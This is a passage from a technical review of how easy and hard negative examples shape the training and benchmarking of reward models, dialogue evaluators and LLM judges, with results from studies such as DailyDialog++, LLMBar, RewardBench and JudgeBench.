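Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on sampled judgments raised their judge's overall benchmark score from 66.1 to 68.8. GRPO closed much of the gap, since the final score was 69.9 with fine-tuning and 68.7 without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of easy examples, because the researchers had removed many of them. But they didn't remove easy examples from the judgments written with a hint, and leaving out all of those judgments lowered the score before GRPO from 68.8 to 68.0.

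An easy question can also produce a hard pair of judgments. Sun and colleagues collect eight judgments for each training example, three from GPT-4o and five from a smaller model. If all eight reach the right verdict, the researchers rank them by the quality of their reasoning and build a preference pair from the ranking. *RubricRM* (2026) does something similar when training a judge of generated images with GRPO. It rewards the judge for its scores on separate aspects of the images as well as for its final choice, so two judgments with the same right verdict can earn different rewards.

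Both arguments also depend on how far training has progressed. A reward model typically starts as a language model with a new scoring layer, and before training its scores may be close to arbitrary. Even irrelevant text isn't an easy negative at that point, because the model doesn't yet reject it. In the two-feature example, the pair that differs on relevance and correctness produces a first update about 3.2 times as large as the correctness pair does.

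In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models benefit from seeing easy pairs first. They made easy pairs by prompting a language model for one good and one deliberately poor response. For hard pairs, they took two ordinary responses and had a larger model choose the better one. Intermediate pairs combined an ordinary response with a good or poor one. They trained reward models on these pairs in different orders, then used each reward model to train a chatbot. GPT-4o compared each chatbot's responses with the original model's. The table gives the share of helpfulness comparisons that the trained chatbot won, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

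| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 93% |
| The same pairs, stages in random order | 85% |
| The same pairs, hard to easy | 81% |
| Easy pairs only | 87% |
| Hard pairs only | 86% |

The first three rows use the same pairs, so the order evidently mattered. But Lin and colleagues also found that hard pairs were mislabeled more often, so starting with easy pairs may have helped partly because their labels were more accurate. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also orders pairs from easy to hard when training with DPO, using the gap between the two responses' ratings.

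### From face recognition to reward models

The idea that easy negatives teach little is older than language model judges. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network to turn each photo of a face into a point, with photos of the same person close together. Each training example consisted of three photos: an "anchor", another photo of the same person, and a photo of someone else. The loss was zero if the stranger's photo was already farther from the anchor than the matching photo was, by at least a set margin. Schroff and colleagues noted that such examples contribute nothing to training and slow it down.

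FaceNet recommended "semi-hard" negatives, photos of other people that are farther from the anchor than the matching photo is, but by less than the margin. Mislabelled and poor-quality photos would have dominated a selection of the hardest negatives, and very hard negatives early in training could make the network collapse and map every face to the same point.

Text retrieval has the same problem. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) linked uninformative negatives to shrinking gradients and argued that a random batch of documents is unlikely to contain informative ones. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) proposed two principles for training without labels: a negative should belong to a different class from the anchor, and the most useful negatives are those the model currently considers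 similar to it. These principles conflict in practice because the examples closest to the anchor are also the most likely to belong to its class, so Robinson and colleagues made the difficulty of the negatives adjustable.

Harder negatives don't fully prevent shortcuts either. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) explains why a model can reach a low contrastive loss while discarding useful features and proposes training models to tell examples apart by several features at once.

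The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) repeats the point that negatives far from the query give a weak signal. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) applies it to models that score single steps of a solution, which are closely related to judges. It rejects random steps from other problems as often too easy, and warns that artificial edits can leave traces a model may exploit. Instead, it uses later steps from the same solution, which may be valid in themselves but come too early in the solution. This increased the number of training pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without further human labelling.

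### Recent evidence

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, tested the fading-signal argument on reward models. They used an existing DPO-trained model to calculate the margin of every pair in four public datasets, then trained a reward model on the 10% with the smallest margins. The table compares its accuracy on two parts of RewardBench with that of models trained on a random 10% and on all the pairs. Chat-Hard, one of the two parts, contains difficult pairs of chat answers.

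| Dataset | Chat-Hard: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All | Reasoning: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Skywork | 77.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3 | 59.8 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

On Chat-Hard, training on the hardest pairs beat training on a random selection every time and on the full dataset in three of four cases, which fits the argument well. On reasoning, it did worse than a random selection in three cases, and with Skywork it scored 22 points lower than the full dataset. Pairs with large margins evidently taught these models something about reasoning. But those were ordinary preference pairs, so the result doesn't show that irrelevant text would also teach them something. Experiments with dialogue evaluators test that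 more directly.

The gradient also has a second part, which the factor σ(−m) leaves out. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that its size depends on how far apart the two texts are in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. For the scoring layer, the relationship is exact:

size of the gradient = σ(−m) × distance between the two representations

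Two programs that differ by one wrong line have similar representations, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model prefers the wrong program. An off-topic answer is probably much farther from the good one. If it is ten times as far away, the easy pair changes the scoring layer more than a hard pair with a margin of 0.5 does, until the easy pair's margin exceeds about 3.2. Easy negatives can therefore dominate early training, when the model is most likely to learn a shortcut.

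Xie and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to pairs with distant representations and more to pairs with close ones. Across two base models and two datasets, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning part rose by between 3 and 8 points. Accuracy on Chat-Hard changed by less than 0.6 points in every case, so uneven distances are not the only reason reward models struggle with subtle faults.

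Researchers disagree about whether a small margin makes a pair useful for training. *Less is More* (2025) recommends the opposite of Qi and colleagues' method for DPO, giving low priority to any pair with a small margin by even one of several measures. It found only a weak correlation between margins from DPO-trained models and margins from separate reward models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also found that existing measures often contradict each other. They propose selecting pairs by the gap between the model's current margin and the margin it should have. By that measure, an off-topic negative is valuable until the model learns to reject it, and then worth very little. A small margin, like a middling success rate, doesn't show why the model is unsure.

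*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that selects prompts a model is likely to get right about half the time. In every setting, the filter raised the share of groups with both right and wrong outputs, which give GRPO a usable signal, by 8 to 19 percentage points. It improved results significantly in four of the five settings where the average predicted success was below one half, and in none of the seven where that average was above one half. The gains came where the filter moved training toward easier prompts, so having more groups with a usable signal was not enough by itself. These models were not judges, but the result suggests that a judge that already gets most pairs right may gain little when a developer replaces easy pairs with harder ones.

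## Do evaluators trained on irrelevant responses recognise subtler faults?

If easy negatives teach a shortcut such as checking relevance, a model whose only negatives were irrelevant texts should reject irrelevant texts but miss subtler faults. Dialogue researchers tested this in 2020, and later experiments repeated parts of the test with other models and other kinds of negatives. All of these experiments studied models that score replies, answers or opinions, rather than models that judge other models' judgments.

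### Random and adversarial replies

A dialogue evaluator scores a possible reply to a conversation. Developers usually trained them with real replies as good examples and replies picked at random from other conversations as negatives. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, argued that these negatives are too easy. They built DailyDialog++, a dataset of about 19,000 short everyday conversations with five acceptable replies each. For 11,429 of these, people also wrote five "adversarial" replies, which are irrelevant but share words or ideas with the conversation.

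The writers reused words from the conversation, or chose synonyms, antonyms and words that often appear alongside them. Two other people then checked each reply and removed or rewrote any that might be acceptable. For the random negatives, the researchers left out short replies that would fit almost anywhere. People who checked 500 of the rest found 95% irrelevant, so about one in twenty was mislabelled.

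Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, give examples of random and adversarial negatives for one conversation. Steven tells Julia that he has proposed to her five times and wants to share his life with her. One random negative is "Let me first look at your work, how you have done it." One adversarial negative is "I shared a large number of ideas with the wedding planner." The first reply is unrelated to marriage, so a model can reject it by subject alone. The second mentions a wedding, so the model has to detect that it doesn't answer a proposal. Another random negative, "Yes of course it's a promise", could almost pass as Julia's acceptance.

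DEB, the main evaluator in the 2020 study, uses BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model that is tiny by current standards. Sai and colleagues trained DEB first on about 654 million Reddit replies and as many random negatives, then on DailyDialog++. Each test set contains equal numbers of acceptable replies and negatives, so guessing would score 50%.

With only random negatives in training, DEB scored 88.29% on the random test and 66.75% on the adversarial one. The second score is that high because DEB accepted about 88% of the acceptable replies, which make up half of the test. It rejected only 45.6% of the adversarial replies, compared with about 89% of the random ones by the same calculation.

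Training on many more easy negatives barely helped BERT on the adversarial test. After Reddit training with hundreds of millions of random negatives, its score rose from 58.10% to 59.82% on that test, and from 72.65% to 84.16% on the random test. But when Sai and colleagues added just 500 adversarial replies to the random negatives from DailyDialog++, the share of adversarial replies that DEB rejected rose from 45.6% to 70.85%.

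The evaluators trained on random negatives also missed an obvious fault. When Sai and colleagues reversed the word order of acceptable replies, DEB still accepted 60% of them, RUBER accepted 71% and BERT+DNN accepted 80%. Random negatives are ordinary sentences, so an evaluator can reject them without using word order.

### Hard negatives alone can lose the easy cases

Sai and colleagues trained five evaluators on random negatives, on adversarial negatives, and on both. The table gives the accuracy of each on the two tests, in percent.

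| Evaluator | Trained on random: random test | Adversarial test | Trained on adversarial: random test | Adversarial test | Trained on both: random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 73.40 | 67.57 | 69.89 | 75.92 | 72.77 | 74.55 |
| BERT+DNN | 74.67 | 60.14 | 60.49 | 87.67 | 73.87 | 86.61 |
| RUBER | 78.18 | 64.96 | 70.82 | 76.50 | 75.11 | 83.88 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.35 | 68.94 | 63.99 | 90.49 | 79.91 | 86.54 |
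| DEB | 88.29 | 66.75 | 86.24 | 82.04 | 88.67 | 92.65 |

After training on adversarial negatives, every evaluator did better on the adversarial test and worse on the random test. DEB lost only 2 points on the random test, but BERT+DNN fell to 60.49% and RUBER-Large to 63.99%. After this training, those two scored highest of the five on the difficult adversarial replies, but they often accepted replies from a different conversation.

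The two-feature judge in the earlier example had the same weakness. After training only on pairs that differ in correctness, it couldn't reject the remark about Canberra. But the adversarial replies may contain shortcuts too. The writers had to reuse words from the conversation, so an evaluator could learn to reject replies that reuse many words and then accept random replies, which reuse almost none. The adversarial replies were also longer, averaging 13.8 words against 10.1 for acceptable ones.

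The results for BERT+DNN, a small network on top of a frozen BERT, fit this suspicion. Its scores had almost no correlation (0.016) with people's ratings of chatbot replies, yet it reached 87.67% on the adversarial test after training on adversarial replies. Such a crude evaluator probably reached that score by relying on simple cues.

Training on both kinds of negatives prevented most of the loss. For DEB, it also raised the adversarial score to 92.65%, more than 10 points above its score after training on adversarial negatives alone. A model trained on both kinds can't treat word reuse as simply good or bad, which may have forced DEB to use better evidence. The combined training set presumably also contained more examples, which could explain some of the gain.

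### Real chatbot replies as a separate test

People following the same instructions wrote the adversarial replies in both the training and test sets, so an evaluator could improve on the test by learning the writers' habits. Gupta and colleagues' experiments help check for this because they used negatives from several sources and compared the evaluators' scores with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of which came from chatbots.

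They generated hard negatives in two ways, both with versions of GPT-2, an early language model:

- Mask-and-fill takes a line related to the conversation, blanks out parts of it, and has the model fill the gaps as if it were replying to a different conversation. For a question about a hotel stay, this produced a reply about enjoying a marriage.
- The keyword method gives the model a different conversation along with words from the real one, or related words, and asks for a reply. For a question about how long it took to get a license, it wrote "We will bring our license and documents."

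Filling a gap can accidentally produce an acceptable reply. To make this less likely, the researchers prevented the model from restoring the original words and made closely related words 100 times less probable. A later method, *Pneg* (2022), has GPT-3 write new adversarial replies using human-written ones as examples.

Each training set combined five random negatives per conversation with five from the method under test. The table shows results for a BERT-based evaluator. A correlation of 1 would mean its scores rise and fall exactly in line with people's ratings.

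| Negatives added to the random ones | Random test | Adversarial test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random replies | 89.34% | 77.82% | 0.296 |
| Acceptable replies with words swapped by rule | 88.60% | 77.23% | 0.324 |
| Similar replies found by a search program | 87.68% | 84.42% | 0.310 |
| Mask-and-fill | 88.32% | 87.45% | 0.338 |
| Keyword method with related words | 89.31% | 87.02% | 0.382 |
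| Human-written adversarial replies | 88.04% | 91.22% | 0.348 |

Training on negatives made by GPT-2 raised accuracy on the human-written adversarial test by more than 9 points, so an evaluator can learn from hard negatives even when they were produced differently from those in the test. Training on human-written negatives gave the highest accuracy on that test, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the training and test replies having the same origin.

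The methods ranked differently on the rated replies. The keyword method did best, and word swaps, which had not helped at all on the adversarial test, clearly beat random replies. The researchers suggest that real chatbot replies contain more of the contradictions and factual errors that word swaps imitate. Every kind of harder negative improved the correlation, but only modestly. A correlation of 0.296 accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's ratings, and 0.382 for about 15%.

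All the evaluators also tended to give low scores to valid but indirect replies. If someone asks "Will you join us for the concert?", the reply "It is supposed to rain this week" makes sense as a polite refusal, but it has little in common with the question. Harder negatives don't directly address this problem, because the evaluator also needs to be trained on good replies that look unlike the preceding conversation.

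### Easy and hard examples of opinions

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) varied the difficulty of the good examples as well as the negatives. They trained an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts are close together. Similarity in such models usually depends on subject and wording, but the researchers wanted two opinions to be close together if the same person would agree with both.

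Each training example had an opinion, a good match with the same stance, and a negative with the opposite stance. A hard negative kept most of the opinion's wording but reversed its stance, for instance by changing "legal" to "illegal". An easy negative expressed the opposite stance in different words. An easy good match kept nearly all the wording, while a hard one rephrased the opinion. Even the easy negatives were on the right subject, which makes them much harder to recognise than a reply from another conversation.

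GPT-4o wrote all four versions for the same 2,000 opinions, so the comparison isolates the effect of difficulty quite well. One test used new examples in which both the match and the negative were hard. The other used 11 datasets in which people had rated or voted on statements. It measured how often the model placed the statement a person preferred closer to that person's own opinion.

| Good match | Negative | Accuracy on people's preferences | Accuracy on hard examples |
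|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Easy | Hard | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard | Easy | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy | Easy | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No training | No training | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Hard negatives helped more than hard matches, and combining them worked best. The all-easy result fits the shortcut argument less well. When both parts are easy, the right text also has the most similar wording, so a model could succeed by comparing words. Comparing words would pick the wrong text on the hard examples, yet all-easy training raised accuracy on them from 48.3% to 71.1%. However, it slightly lowered accuracy on people's preferences.

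The loss may explain part of this. Blair and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss, with a margin equal to the difference between two cosine similarities:

m = cos(opinion, match) − cos(opinion, negative)

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so m can't exceed 2 and the factor σ(−m) can't fall below 0.119. If the similarities are 0.95 and 0.75, the factor is 0.45. Easy examples therefore provide a substantial signal throughout training, whereas in an ordinary reward model that signal would fade. The model also seems to have contained information about stance from the start. A simple linear transformation of the untrained model's output, fitted to people's preferences on each topic, scored 81.1% on the hard examples. Training may have needed only to give that information more weight.

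This comparison used the settings that worked best for hard examples, which puts easy ones at a disadvantage. When the researchers chose settings for a similar set of easy examples, the model scored 67.0% on people's preferences and 59.3% on the hard test examples, both better than with no training. Their main model, trained on hard examples, scored 68.6% and 80.0%. Hard training was therefore better by about 21 points on test examples written with the same prompt as its training data, but by only 1.6 points on people's preferences. Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that a test made in the same way as the training data can exaggerate the benefit.

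### Larger language models

Developers have also used random pairing with larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024), a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 learned partly from existing inputs and outputs paired at random.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared negatives of different difficulty on Mistral-7B, a model about 60 times the size of DEB. They used multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. One copy of the model trained on correct answers and another on wrong ones, each by ordinary fine-tuning. The score of an answer was the difference between its log probabilities under the two copies:

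score = log p⁺(answer | question) − log p⁻(answer | question)

For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near-miss negative was "salt water", another option from the same question. An unrelated negative was "is playing the piano", from a different test. The original model answered 60% of the test questions correctly, and the copy trained on correct answers answered 66%. Adding a copy trained on unrelated negatives raised this to about 70%, and adding one trained on near-misses raised it to 81%.

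The scorer therefore learned something from irrelevant text, but much more from near-misses. The wrong options in the training and test questions came from the same collection, so part of the 81% may reflect how exam writers phrase wrong answers. The fading-signal argument doesn't apply directly here, since each copy was trained separately and there was no margin to grow too large.

The closest experiment with a current model is in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), who are not the Li and colleagues who filtered judgments with GPT-4o. They trained reward models, which score answers without writing any reasoning, to prefer the real caption of a picture over a bad one. The reward models were built on Qwen3-VL, which handles text and images. The easy negatives were captions of other pictures, and the harder ones were altered versions of the right caption,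 some with a single changed detail, such as a blue fence instead of a red one.

The 2-billion-parameter reward model trained with only captions of other pictures as negatives reached 99% accuracy on pairs like those it had trained on. It scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of paired answers about images. An untrained version that chose the more probable answer scored 56.3%, and a reward model trained on altered captions scored 58.2%.

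The benchmark gap may come entirely from a preference for a certain length. Li and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark's safety and bias section mostly reflect answer length. On that section, the reward model trained on other pictures' captions scored 22.4%, and the one trained on altered captions scored 45.1%. A rough calculation from the paper's other results suggests that the section makes up about 11% of the benchmark, enough to account for the whole gap. If so, easy negatives did harm by leaving a length preference uncorrected, as described earlier, and did not make the model noticeably worse at the other questions.

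Li and colleagues ran a similar test with generated images. The easy negative was an image made for another prompt, and the hard negative was made from a slightly altered version of the same prompt. Agreement with the benchmark's labels was 52.7% after training on easy negatives and 56.0% after training on hard ones. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 53.2%. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between the two training methods is suggestive at best.

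The paper also gives a mathematical reason why random negatives may not teach accuracy, however long training lasts. If the negatives are captions drawn at random from other pictures, the score that minimises the loss is, apart from a constant,

s(image, caption) = (1/β) × log [ p(caption | image) / p(caption) ]

The ratio measures how much more likely a caption is for this picture than for pictures in general, and β is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose a caption is determined by its topic t and its quality z, and careless captions are equally common for every picture. Then

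p(caption | image) / p(caption) = [ p(t | image) × p(z) ] / [ p(t) × p(z) ] = p(t | image) / p(t)

The quality term cancels, so a careful caption and a careless one on the same topic get the same score. A model that learns to evaluate judgments from mismatched examples could have the same problem, because a false reason can fit the question as well as a true one.

This is a simplified model, though. In real data, people are more likely to write "red fence" about a picture that has one, so the ratio retains some information about accuracy. Hamdan and Yuret's results suggest the same. Their copy trained on unrelated answers probably learned how likely an answer is regardless of the question. That would make their score close to this ratio, yet using the score still improved accuracy by about 4 points.

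Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) also found random negatives useful. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, they trained text reward models to prefer the real continuation of a web page over continuations of other pages. Training on 11 million tokens (words or parts of words) from mostly mathematical pages steadily improved results on RewardBench and its successor. A continuation from the wrong page is often on a related subject when most pages are about mathematics, so these negatives are probably harder than completely unrelated responses.

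Difficulty may matter less than the kind of fault. Li and colleagues trained three more reward models on captions with one detail changed, three details changed, or as many colours, numbers, sizes and positions changed as possible (13.6 changes on average). More changes made the negatives much easier, and accuracy on pairs of the same kind rose from 82% to 99.6%. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench (67.3% with one change and 68.1% with all of them) and the overall score on a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench (70.9% and 70.7%), hardly changed. The score on VL-RewardBench's general questions dropped from 63% to 55%, but there are only 181 of them. A caption with a dozen wrong details is easy to reject, but unlike a caption of another picture, it still gives the model practice in comparing details with the image.

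## How reliable are judges on tests built from close contrasts and distractors?

Easy negatives cause problems in tests as well as in training. If the worse answer in a test item is about another subject, a judge that checks only relevance gets the item right, and its score overstates its ability. Researchers therefore write items in which the two answers differ in one small respect or the worse answer has some attractive feature. They developed these techniques before judge models became common. The tests described below all evaluate judges of answers, not judges of judges.

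### Misleading sentences and small edits

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a distractor to the end of each paragraph. A distractor is attractive but irrelevant or wrong material placed where it may mislead. One program correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

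Software made each distractor by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, supplying a fake answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed statements that contradicted the right answer. The distractors lowered the average F1 score across sixteen programs from 75% to 36%. F1 measures the word overlap between a program's answer and the right one.

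Part of that drop came from how the researchers selected distractors. They had up to five versions of each and counted only the one that lowered the program's score the most, which understates ability. One program's score fell from 80.0% to 34.2% under this rule, but only to 46.9% with a version picked at random. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under the same rule and to 89.2% with a random version.

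Training on distractors can also create a new shortcut. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) warns that a model can learn to ignore distractors that always follow the same pattern, and therefore varies both their position and their fake answers.

A contrast set is a group of test items that differ by small edits that change the correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten existing datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. One original item pairs two pictures with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats" or "similarly" to "differently" makes the statement false. The length and most of the words stay the same, so a model can't use them to tell the true statement from the false ones.

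On film reviews, a model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original items to 84.2% on the edited ones. On a reading test that requires arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits hadn't simply made the items unclear. They wrote the edits without looking at a model's mistakes, because items that fool one model may reflect that model's quirks.

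### Scoring whole groups

Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets every item right. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a judge of judges compares the good judgment about February 2028 with each of the four bad ones listed earlier. If it is right 90% of the time on each pair and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it gets all four right is

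0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66%. A judge that guesses would get all four right about 6% of the time.

The share of groups a judge gets completely right depends on how its mistakes are distributed. With four judgments per group, a judge with 90% accuracy gets 90% of the groups completely right if its mistakes fill whole groups, but only 60% if no group contains more than one mistake.

Comparing the measured consistency with the consistency expected from independent mistakes can therefore reveal a shortcut. Each film review had one edited version, so independent mistakes would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, which is close to the measured 77.8%.

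A grammar test gave a different result. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong with "ate", but changing "forks" to "meatballs" makes them belong with "spaghetti". A program got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right. If its mistakes were independent, it would have gotten both sentences in a pair right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. It often gave the same answer before and after the edit, so it was right on one sentence and wrong on the other.

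A good result on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, a model may still fail on edits the set doesn't include.

### How the main tests of judges build their pairs

LLMBar, described by Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, contains 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. A "natural" set of 100 pairs comes from existing datasets, after the researchers corrected or removed pairs without a clearly better answer. The other 319 pairs are "adversarial", and the largest group of these, with 134 pairs, uses neighbouring instructions:

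1. For each instruction, a program finds the most similar instruction in the same dataset whose similarity is below a set limit, so that the two still ask for different things.
2. A fairly weak model answers the original instruction. This is the good answer.
3. The bad answer is a response to the neighbouring instruction, written by a stronger model or a person.
4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compare the answers in both orders. The researchers drop the pair if most of the eight verdicts are right.
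5. The researchers check the remaining pairs by hand and correct or remove the faulty ones.

The bad answer is slightly off topic, like the negatives in Self-Taught Evaluators, and is often better written than the good answer, which makes it hard to reject. GPT-4 wrote the altered instructions for another 92 pairs and deliberately unhelpful answers for 47, and the researchers made the last 46 pairs by hand. Two experts agreed 94% of the time on a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs.

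With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs and 64.2% of the neighbouring-instruction pairs. On the latter, it gave the same verdict 89.6% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. Given its accuracy on these pairs, it must have chosen the off-topic answer in both orders for about 31% of them. Random errors would rarely be this consistent, so something about the off-topic answers, probably their polish, led GPT-4 to choose them.

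A reward model did far worse. It scored 68.0% on the natural pairs and 17.9% on the neighbouring-instruction pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4's accuracy on the neighbouring-instruction pairs rose to 85.4% when it was given rules that prioritised following the instruction, and also wrote its own criteria and its own answer for comparison. With only the rules, adding written reasoning lowered its average accuracy across the adversarial groups from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

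*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) combines LLMBar with other sources into a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in four parts: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Most of the 358 Chat pairs set a strong answer against a much weaker one, such as a GPT-4 Turbo answer against one from the small Alpaca model. Chat Hard has 456 pairs: all 419 from LLMBar, natural and adversarial, and 37 from MT-Bench whose answers had similar ratings.

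LLMBar's adversarial pairs make up 70% of Chat Hard. So when Qi and colleagues improved scores on it by training on small-margin pairs, the gain probably came largely from the model getting better at resisting attractive answers that don't follow the instruction.

FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a reward model from 2024, scored 99.4% on Chat and 65.1% on Chat Hard, or about 2 mistakes in 358 pairs and 159 in 456. Larger general-purpose models had a similar gap. In *RevisEval* (2024), GPT-4o-mini scored 96.4% on Chat and 60.1% on Chat Hard, and GPT-4o scored 98.6% and 79.2%. Good accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't guarantee that a judge stays reliable once developers train another model against it. Both *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this.

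*RM-Bench* (2024) separates the content of an answer from its style. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of the roughly 1,330 prompts in *RM-Bench* has three good answers and three bad ones, and each set has one concise answer, one detailed answer in plain text and one detailed answer with formatting. Comparing every good answer with every bad one gives nine pairs. In three "easy" pairs the good answer has the more elaborate style, in three "normal" pairs the styles match, and in three "hard" pairs the bad answer is more elaborate. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on the easy pairs, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. *RM-Bench* reports on nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer.

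*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) converts difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of answers, only one of which is objectively correct. The same model writes both answers in a pair, which removes most of the difference in style. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) lists 350 pairs written by GPT-4-class models and 270 by Claude-3-class models.

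A judge often has to solve the question to choose correctly, so the score partly measures problem-solving. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing in the original study. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models scored between 59% and 64%.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people and gives the judge more answers to choose from. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,865 cases in this test, divided into six groups. In all but one of these groups, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. If a judge were 90% accurate at comparing the good answer with each bad one, and its mistakes were independent, it would choose the good answer in all three comparisons 73% of the time. The comparisons share a good answer, though, so mistakes probably cluster and the actual figure would be somewhat higher.

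### How newer judges do

The studies below don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* compares seven judges, the most capable being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge chose the right answer in both orders of presentation. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%. JudgeBench-Pro is a 1,178-pair version of JudgeBench in which other researchers added features meant to trigger judges' biases.

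| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 7.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the ordinary pairs well, so close contrasts don't make every judge unreliable. The added features lowered all seven judges' scores, but by very different amounts. The two Claude models scored almost the same on JudgeBench but 19 points apart on JudgeBench-Pro. Four judges scored below 25%, so the added features, the order of the answers or both must have pushed them systematically toward wrong verdicts.

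### Two ways to collect hard items

The same project also built a test with one known fault in each bad answer. The researchers took 2,092 questions from medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded the known correct answer into a short explanation where necessary, then wrote a bad version with one of four faults:

- an invented fact;
- a reversed logical relationship, such as cause and effect;
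- an overclaim that turns a qualified statement into an absolute one;
- an omission of an essential condition, such as an exception to a legal rule.

Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, which left little room to distinguish them, so the researchers made two harder sets. The first, Hard-Empirical, contains the 245 questions that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. The researchers then reported the same seven judges' scores on those questions.

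This is circular, because the judges' mistakes determine which questions count as hard. Suppose seven judges are each right 95% of the time on every question, and their mistakes are pure chance. The probability that at least one of them is wrong on a given question is

1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.302

On the selected questions, each judge's error rate is then 0.05 ÷ 0.302, or about 17%, so its accuracy drops from 95% to 83% even though no question is harder than any other. An eighth judge of the same ability, whose mistakes did not affect the selection, would still score 95%.

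Selection also lowers weak judges' scores more, because they make more of the mistakes used to choose the questions. GPT-4o-mini got about 27% of the Hard-Empirical questions right, calculated from the paper's other figures, so most of the set was probably chosen because of its own errors. Invented facts, a particular weakness of GPT-4o-mini, make up 62% of the set, compared with a quarter of the full test.

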